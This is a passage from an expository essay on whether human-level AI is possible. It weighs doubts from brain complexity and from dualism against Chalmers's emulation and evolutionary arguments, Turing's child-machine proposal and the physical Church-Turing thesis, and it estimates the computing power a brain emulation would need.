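# Whether human-level artificial intelligence can be built: the doubts from complexity and from a non-physical mind

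## What is being asked, and the terms the debate uses

Human-level artificial intelligence (or artificial general intelligence, AGI) is a machine that performs at least as well as a typical human across the full range of intellectual tasks. People who think nobody will ever build one tend to give one of two reasons. Some say the brain, or the behaviour it produces, is too complex, with too many interacting parts and too much variation for engineers to copy it, model it or train a machine to match it. Others hold that the human mind contains something non-physical, perhaps a soul, which no machine could have.

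Neither reason depends on the other. A neuroscientist can believe the mind is entirely physical and still think the brain is too complex to reproduce. Someone who believes in the soul can accept that engineers might one day simulate every cell in the brain and still expect the simulation to fail, because they believe the soul does the thinking. Answering one doubt therefore does not answer the other. A much faster computer, for example, ought to interest the neuroscientist but would not address the believer's objection.

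### What a machine does and what it experiences

On this definition, whether a machine has reached human level depends only on what it does. The philosopher David Chalmers uses a similar definition in *The Singularity* (2010). His threshold is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he stipulates that intelligence is measured only by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce. He therefore does not need to settle whether such machines would have minds before arguing that they will come. Part of his argument is that a close enough simulation of a brain would behave as the brain does. He thinks that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

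*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that *AGI* has no agreed definition. Many definitions come from the companies that build the models, which ties each definition to the strengths of one company's product. The same paper mentions that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. Her evidence is that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. That evidence would not be enough for someone whose definition requires the full range of intellectual tasks, because it covers only coding.

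Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly leave out consciousness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 analysis of nine definitions and case studies, dating from the 1950s onwards, which concluded that an AGI need not show any sign of consciousness or sentience. On that account, a system qualifies by the tasks it can perform, regardless of the processes behind them. These include cognitive tasks such as arithmetic and "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a human for clarification. Skill with a physical body makes a system more general but is not required.

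*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a "process-centric" camp of cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and some AI researchers who use the word "intelligence" differently. They hold that real intelligence has to involve human-like inner processes, including consciousness and genuine understanding, and that a machine that reproduces the outward signs of an ability by some other mechanism only mimics it. A member of this camp could watch a machine outdo people at every intellectual task and still decline to call it intelligent, but would be disputing the meaning of the word rather than the machine's performance.

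Consciousness here means having experiences. A being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being, as it probably does for a bat and probably does not for a stone. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do and consciousness as, at least primarily, a matter of something else. In principle either could occur without the other. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had already separated the two in 1950, when he wrote that consciousness was mysterious but that nobody needed to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

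The question of whether machines can be conscious may not be fully separate from the question of what they can do. Seth allows that consciousness might be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. If it were necessary, and machines could not be conscious, they would fail at certain tasks. Anyone who argues that a lack of consciousness limits what machines can do has to show that some tasks require it.

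### Two arguments that leave performance alone

John Searle made the most famous argument against machine understanding in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will answer no, although the story never says so, and Schank's programs could give similar answers. Searle wanted to refute what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

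In Searle's thought experiment, the Chinese room, he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he can follow them by looking at the shapes alone. He does not know that the people outside are sending in stories and questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Even if the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker, he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

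Many of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. One could insist that he now contains a second system that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands English. Searle thought this assumed what was in dispute, since the only reason to believe it was that the man gave the right answers.

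The Chinese Room argument assumes a machine that performs as well as a native speaker, and concerns what else is true of that machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle did not direct the argument at weak AI, and in later years he described its conclusion in terms of consciousness and "intentionality", the property thoughts have of being about something.

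Searle did not think that minds are non-physical either. In his view, brains are machines that think, and an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He accused supporters of strong AI of a hidden dualism, because they treated the mind as a program that could run on anything and so had no essential connection with the brain.

Seth reaches a related conclusion on more biological grounds. His position, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle used the same name for a somewhat different view.) Seth's opponents are functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on a system's functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever they are made of. Computational functionalists add that the organisation that matters is a computation. If so, a silicon chip running the right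 computation would be conscious.

Seth doubts that anyone can separate the brain's organisation from its living material. Computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware. In a brain, some of the spikes by which neurons signal also seem to protect the cells from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so signalling is hard to separate from staying alive. Living cells also continually rebuild their own material, which computers do not. Seth connects experience, especially emotion and mood, to the brain's predictions about the state of the body it has to regulate. He thinks all this makes computational functionalism less plausible, but does not claim to have disproved it. If consciousness does depend on life, simulating a brain need not produce experience, because simulating a process does not reproduce all its physical effects.

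Seth treats intelligence differently. Because intelligence is largely about doing things, a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may count as intelligent. Computers do play chess, for example, even if they lack a humanlike grasp of the game. More tentatively, Seth raises the possibility that some patterns of organisation that matter for intelligence occur only in living things and can never be adequately simulated. That would be a doubt about performance, so it belongs with the worries about complexity. Someone could accept it without accepting biological naturalism, or the reverse.

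### Four senses of "impossible"

A person who calls human-level AI impossible could mean at least four things.

Something is *logically* impossible if supposing it leads to a contradiction. One example is a program that solves the halting problem, which Seth cites as a limit on digital computation. Such a program, the inspector, would examine any program together with its input and always report correctly whether it will eventually stop. If the inspector existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the inspector on its own code, then loops for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops for ever". The inspector would be wrong about this second program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. So no such inspector can exist, however much time and memory the computer has.

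Other things involve no contradiction, but the *laws of nature* forbid them. Chalmers discusses a scenario in which artificial designers double their own speed after two years, again after one more year, again after six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, when the speed would become infinite. The arithmetic is consistent, but relativity and quantum mechanics, if correct, rule the outcome out. It would also be impossible in a classical universe with only a finite amount of energy.

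A third kind of obstacle is a lack of *feasible resources*. The laws of nature would allow the thing, but it would take more time, material or computing power than anyone could ever muster. Seth takes an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, about a plan to replace a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that drifts freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. No law of physics forbids a nitric oxide sensor, but the plan would need too many of them. Computer scientists similarly call a problem "intractable" when a procedure for solving it exists but the resources it needs grow too fast with the size of the problem.

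Last, something may be out of reach *by present methods*. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that the main bottleneck for AI was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100. The two claims are compatible because a limit on present methods may not apply to later ones.

Doubts from complexity are usually about whether building human-level AI would take more resources than is feasible, though some people who hold them make a stronger claim. But if the mind has a non-physical part that machines cannot have, more computing power would not help.

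### Physicalism and the kinds of dualism

Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by physical facts. When someone stubs a toe, nerve signals travel to the brain, the brain responds, the person yelps, and it hurts. Physicalists hold that the pain is part of this bodily process or follows from it, and that a complete account of the nerves and the brain would leave nothing out.

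Dualists think that something would be left out, but they disagree about what. Substance dualists hold that the mind or soul is a separate thing from the body. On this view, when a pupil raises an arm in class, a non-physical self that has the use of a body decides to raise it. René Descartes, the best-known defender of the position, used "substance" to mean something that can exist by itself. Property dualists hold that there is only the brain, but that it has non-physical properties as well as physical ones, chiefly conscious experience. On their view, the brain of the person with the stubbed toe has a weight and a pattern of electrical activity, and it also has the painfulness, which no physical description captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) notes that until the early twentieth century many people thought about life in much the same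 way, because living things seemed to need an irreducible "vital force".

Dualists also disagree about what the non-physical mind does. Interactionism is the view that it changes what the body does. On this view, the stubbed toe causes a pain in the mind, the pain makes the person yelp, and the pupil's non-physical decision lifts the arm. This is close to what most people assume in daily life. Philosophers have long disputed whether interactionism is compatible with causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.

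Epiphenomenalists hold that the body affects the mind but the mind never affects the body. When someone is hurt and yelps, in their view, brain activity causes both the pain and the yelp, and the pain contributes nothing to the yelp. The biologist Thomas Huxley popularized the idea in the nineteenth century, partly because of his observations of frog reflexes. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that pain plays no part in making people cry out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes epiphenomenalism as a fall-back position that people adopt when the alternatives look worse.

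This disagreement about causes matters more to the question of what machines can do than the one about substances and properties. If interactionists are right, some human behaviour depends on a non-physical contribution, and a machine without it might perform worse than people. Epiphenomenalists hold that physical causes produce everything people say and do, so on their view the existence of a non-physical mind is not in itself a reason to expect a machine to perform worse.

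Physicalism is the most common view among philosophers, but not a consensus. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51% of the professional philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards materialism about consciousness. Another 22% favoured dualism, and 8% favoured panpsychism, the view that the things physics describes are fundamentally at least partly mental. Idealism, the view that matter is fundamentally mental, was not an option in that question, but 7% favoured it in a separate question about the external world. Hedda Hassel Mørch's *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023) also describes a physicalist majority and a significant minority of dissenters. The reasons she gives for their dissent include the apparent impossibility of fully explaining consciousness, or of capturing what it is like to see red.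 These figures don't measure how many philosophers doubt that human-level AI is possible, because the survey question was about consciousness and the 22% who favoured dualism may include epiphenomenalists as well as interactionists.

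## The case that human-level AI can be built

The brain is a working example of human-level intelligence, and evolution produced it without foresight. Chalmers built an argument on each of these facts. He wrote both arguments out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Copying the brain

The first is the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
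2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

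In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and Chalmers sees nothing in biology or physics to suggest that the brain is an exception. He supports the second premise by claiming that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that a close enough simulation of them will emulate any machine. He adds that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems, and he sees no sign of a limit. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves approximately as the brain does and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

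The well-known opponents of AI must deny different premises of Chalmers's argument. J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, denies that the brain is a machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose deny that a computational machine could emulate human thought. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block deny that an emulation would necessarily have a mind or be intelligent. Searle and Block's objection does not affect Chalmers's conclusion, which is only about behaviour.

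Several critics worried that an artificial system would lack something that human intelligence depends on, such as a body or a culture. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that engineers could put the system in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. Another commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time Chalmers allowed. Chalmers said he had chosen a timescale of centuries partly for that reason. He expected researchers to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

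### Machines that are not computers

Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but allows that it is still a mechanical system. If so, engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Dreyfus denies that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. The brain could still be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, which engineers can also build.

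The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord made the related objection that humans can do things that neither AI nor any Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can do. Chalmers saw little reason to believe the claim about humans. But if it were true, and humans are natural systems, then some natural process must give them the extra ability, and he saw no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use that process too.

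On this reply, human-level AI would still be possible if Penrose were right, but no program running on today's data centres would achieve it. Engineers would first have to discover which physical process to exploit. Someone who doubts only that *computers* can match people could therefore accept everything Chalmers says here.

Chalmers does not claim to have ruled out the objection that the brain might not be a mechanical system, or that non-mechanical processes might play a part in its working. He thinks this view goes most naturally with a strong Cartesian dualism, a form of interactionism. Engineers might still find a way to emulate or create the non-physical processes, though that is not obvious. If they could not, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, but he sees little evidence for this one. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour,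 he sees little reason to think its role would be impossible to emulate. Still, he says the matter is not "entirely settled" while we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

### Evolution did it once

According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can produce human-level AI before long and, absent defeaters, we will. The reasoning is that people have intelligence and forethought, which evolution lacked, so in principle they should be able to get the same result much faster.

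An opponent could deny that evolution produced intelligence, or say that it did so by a process we cannot mechanically repeat. Evolution might have needed help from a superior intelligence, some other non-mechanical process, an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. To make clear what such an opponent has to deny, Chalmers rewords both premises to say that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". People who believe in supernatural intervention, non-mechanical processes or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise. The second becomes easier to accept, because engineers would no longer have to reproduce a miracle for it to be true.

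The appeal to luck is hard to dismiss because all observers find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose. The fact that it arose here therefore does not by itself show that it arises easily. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, ask the reader to imagine that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would find that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded on almost every planet with life.

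How much this matters depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. On one approach, the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories with more observers, including the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this suspicious because it settles the question with almost no biological evidence. That evidence matters more on the rival approaches. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly clever after their lineages split from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three possible interpretations: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor, the last step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee may be the hard one, or the ancestor may have had an unusually lucky nervous system that was easy to extend. Shulman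 and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but that it rules out many versions of that idea and so should raise one's confidence in human-level AI.

Shulman and Bostrom also distinguish two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not too hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument requires an independent reason to be optimistic about engineers. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power that would take. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10<sup>24</sup>, and raised the figure to 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for other animals. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup>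 and 10<sup>44</sup> calculations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron includes. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup> per second.

Engineers could avoid much of that work. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the work by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, so their estimate leaves the practical question open.

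Because of these worries, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his 2012 reply and relied mainly on the emulation argument. Even so, luck affects only how hard it is to produce human-level intelligence. If evolution worked mechanically, then one success, however improbable, is enough to show that mechanical processes can produce it.

### Educating a simple machine

Turing (1950) had already proposed a method that requires neither copying a brain nor replaying evolution. He considered how to program a machine to pass for a human in written conversation, and first estimated the work of writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that it would need no more than about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".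 He thought a quicker method was desirable.

Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the result of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. One could therefore program something like a child's mind and teach it, rather than program an adult mind directly. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program easily. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another.

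Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. But such signals carry little information. Turing remarked that a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher would therefore also need other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox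 to call the experiment a success. He expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine.

This route is the closest of those described here to how companies now make AI systems. The developers of a large language model write a learning procedure and choose the structure of a network. They train the network on text, then adjust its behaviour with reward signals, and they understand only part of how the resulting network works. The largest difference is the amount of teaching. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, but a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

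Nobody understands the workings of an adult mind, which would be a serious problem if engineers had to write them down. Turing proposed teaching a machine that learns, which wouldn't require that understanding, so the lack of it isn't enough to support a doubt about complexity. Chalmers made much the same point in reply to Igor Aleksander, who had argued that designing a machine more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers said that machine learning might arrive at intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. But Turing offered a research plan, not a proof that it would work. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and said that the only really satisfactory support would come from doing the experiment.

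### The argument from physics

A more ambitious argument is that the laws of physics imply a computer could do whatever a brain does. It begins with the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a version of the Church-Turing thesis. Roughly, the thesis is that a Turing machine could work out anything a person could by following a step-by-step procedure with pencil and paper.

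The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, every attempt to define step-by-step calculation exactly has picked out the same class of functions. But the thesis is about people doing calculations, and a brain does much else. In 1980 Turing's student Robin Gandy proved a related result for machines that work in separate steps, each of which determines the next. His result doesn't settle whether a brain is such a machine.

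*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that an argument about brains needs the *physical* Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine could in principle simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes. This claim is much stronger and more controversial than the original Church-Turing thesis. People often overlook the difference, and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls the mistake of arguing without the physical thesis the "Church-Turing fallacy". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) likewise complained that computational theories of mind assume mental processes are computable, when that is at best an open question.

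Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, gave the physical claim its best-known form, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. According to this principle, a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system, which includes any object that someone could experiment on. A simulation is perfect if some program makes the computer give the same possible results as the system, with the same probabilities, whenever the two are prepared and measured in corresponding ways. A computer works by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it moves, the movement depends only on a finite part of it, and the rule for the movement can be stated finitely. This excludes a computer that performs infinitely many operations at once.

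An ordinary Turing machine does not meet this standard in classical physics. A classical object's position and speed can vary continuously, so it has more possible states than there are finite inputs for the machine's tape, and the machine can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot, but it is faster at some tasks. According to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026), it is widely expected that ordinary computers cannot efficiently do everything that quantum mechanics can. An emulation only has to reproduce approximate behaviour, so it may not matter much that an ordinary computer cannot simulate perfectly, but the difference in speed might matter.

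The argument from this principle to AI takes three steps, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out before attacking them. First, the brain is a finitely realizable physical system. Second, physical laws govern how it changes over time. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system after a time *t* is its starting state transformed by

U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>

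where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and the interactions among its parts, and ħ is a constant of nature. Third, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any precision. So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

### Three objections to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but they hold that human-level AI is impossible, and they reject the argument from physics for three reasons.

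They first object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that physics gives us very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. Deutsch would agree that nobody has proved the principle. He compares it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute, though a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. Physicists could in principle discover a device that solves problems no Turing machine can solve. They have not done so yet, and *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that nobody has shown that any of the proposed devices could physically be built. This is some evidence for the principle, though not proof. A critic who wants to use this objection to show that AI is impossible, and not just to leave the question open, would have to find an uncomputable process in nature and show that intelligence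 depends on it.

The second objection is more serious. The argument shows that a computer could simulate a brain if given its Hamiltonian and starting state, but Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can obtain either. One would need the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and a description of the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had this information.

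This seems right as an objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but human-level AI may not require such a copy. Two people's brains differ in the state of almost every particle, and both people are intelligent, so most of that detail cannot be essential to intelligence. Emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and a description of cells and their connections might be enough for that. Turing's method does not require measuring a brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith argue separately that learning from data will fail too, because human behaviour and its surroundings are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that past samples are not a reliable guide to what comes next.

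Their third objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce one possible course of events and leave the rest of the world as hard to forecast as before. This is true, but people cannot forecast the world in that way either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to unpredictable processes without any preparation, and that this is what they call intelligence. An exact simulation of a brain, connected to cameras, microphones and a body that supplied the right signals, should respond just as adequately. Human-level AI only has to cope with an open environment as well as a typical person does, so the objection does not show that it is impossible.

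The second objection does limit the argument from physics, because showing that a simulation is possible in principle does not show how to build one. Landgrebe and Smith say that in-principle simulability is compatible with their view. Deutsch, on the other side, drew the same distinction in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He wrote that human-level AI "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate anything the laws of physics require objects to do. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 was better placed to program such a system than Turing would have been. He also thought it futile to treat such an AI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, an approach close to the one Turing had recommended. The principle that convinced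 him human-level AI was possible does not show which method would work, or how much time and memory would be enough.

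## The doubt that the brain is too large and detailed to copy

Even if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the brain may have too many intricate parts for anyone ever to do it. Peter Kassan estimated the scale of the problem in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 essay in *Skeptic* magazine. The cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most associated with intelligence, contains about 30 billion neurons and a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Synapses vary in their speed and in the chemicals they use. After asking two specialists, Kassan estimated that describing a single synapse would take at least ten thousand numbers and perhaps millions, and that a computer might have to process them all a thousand times a second. The artificial neural networks of the time used one number per connection.

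Kassan also estimated the size of the software. If each synapse needed only one line of code, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. At the lowest error rate ever observed in software, it would contain about 20 trillion errors. He put the chance of finishing such a project at "effectively zero".

Kassan's software estimate is the weaker part of his case. He granted that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he called the distinction unimportant. It matters a great deal in practice, because programmers have to write and correct every line of code, whereas a scanner or a learning procedure can supply data. A large language model, for example, contains billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

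### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Counting synapses understates the problem if neurons do much of their computing internally. The simplest models treat a neuron as a point that adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. But a real neuron has branches that can be at different voltages, and proteins called ion channels affect how signals spread along the branches and combine. More realistic models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the voltage in each one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes about 0.3 million arithmetic operations per second as a point and about 4 million with five compartments.

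A map of a brain's wiring also leaves out most of the chemistry of its synapses. Researchers make such a map, called a connectome, by slicing preserved tissue very thinly, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The connectome shows which neurons connect, but little about which chemicals each synapse releases or which receptors pick them up. These chemicals and receptors help to determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

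Some signals between neurons do not pass through synapses. The millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons but makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells. Randi and colleagues measured signals between 23,433 pairs of the worm's neurons by activating neurons in its head with light and recording how the others responded. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because of communication outside the synapses. This is some of the best evidence for the doubt, since biologists had the wiring diagram for decades and studying it more carefully would not have revealed those signals. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain but can track only a few of them in a living animal.

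### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that such discoveries are typical. In the central passage of their essay, quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they say that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they usually need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought it would slow brain science a great deal, because evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

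Kassan had given two examples. In thirty years, the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen from 3–10 billion to 100 billion. Biologists had long assumed that glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, only held neurons in place. Then evidence emerged that glial cells might matter nearly as much as neurons to thinking and learning.

One reply is that copying a brain does not require understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, points out that scanners let people simulate systems they do not understand. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves had already accepted that good scans might become available, but said that modellers would still need to know how the scanned parts behave. The worm's wiring diagram supports their point, since it was a good scan but was not enough to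 predict the worm's signals. But someone copying a brain would need to know only how each part behaves, which is much less than understanding how the parts together produce thought.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts Allen and Greaves were attacking, argues that the brain is less complicated than it looks because a small genome builds it. In Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, he puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, so ordinary data compression reduces it to about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He thinks a full description of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, millions of times more. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he explains that the gap arises because the genome specifies processes that start with some randomness and then organise themselves.

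In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers called the argument bogus and complained that Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would reverse-engineer a brain. Myers seems right about copying. A genome does nothing outside a living cell, so anyone starting from it would have to simulate the growth of an embryo or find another process that does the same job. It also contains nothing that a person has learned. But Kurzweil's figures suggest that nobody has to specify a thousand trillion synapses one by one to produce intelligence, since in every human being a much shorter set of instructions has been enough, together with a body to carry them out and years of experience.

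### How much computing a copy would need

A rough estimate multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the number of signals per second. Kassan's figures imply about 33,000 synapses for each cortical neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that energy calculations for the rodent cortex assume neurons fire about four times a second on average. If the human cortex is similar, and each signal arriving at a synapse costs one operation, the total is

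30 billion × 33,000 × 4 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

That assumes the computer can ignore a synapse between signals and treat it as a single number. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| What the computer has to update | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One number per synapse, 4 times a second | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| One number per synapse, 1,000 times a second | 10<sup>18</sup> |
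| 10,000 numbers per synapse, 1,000 times a second | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| A million numbers per synapse, 1,000 times a second | 10<sup>24</sup> |

The last figure is 250 million times the first, though the number of neurons and synapses is the same in every row. Kurzweil's own estimate for the brain, in an Edge talk called *The Singularity*, was 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, near the bottom of the range. Applying the mouse figures to a brain of 100 billion neurons gives between 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, if a human neuron takes no more computation to simulate than a mouse neuron.

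Current hardware falls in the middle of this range. A Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's AI chips, can perform at least 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and has 288 gigabytes of memory. AI companies now build clusters of a hundred thousand such chips or more. A cluster of that size could perform at least 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and would have about 29 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That is enough computing power for the first two rows of the table. It is also enough memory, since storing one four-byte number per synapse would take 4 petabytes. For the third row, the cluster could need about a thousand times more of both.

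Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain before raw computing speed does. For example, one chip can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain in real time, but the simulation would need one or two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip has.

The two lower rows are probably too pessimistic. Many properties of a synapse, such as its size, change very little from one thousandth of a second to the next, so a computer would not have to recalculate them each time. But nobody knows which details a simulation can safely omit. Small errors in each neuron might cancel out across a whole brain, or they might add up to wildly different behaviour. A writer in The New Atlantis raised this problem in 2009 about an IBM simulation that its researchers had called "cat-scale". Its neurons were very simple.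 The writer observed that the researchers could have simplified them further, simulated more of them and called the result "human-scale", which would have meant just as little. More recent simulations on large clusters approach the human brain in size. They show that computers can handle that many simplified neurons, but not that the result would behave like a brain.

### How far emulation has come

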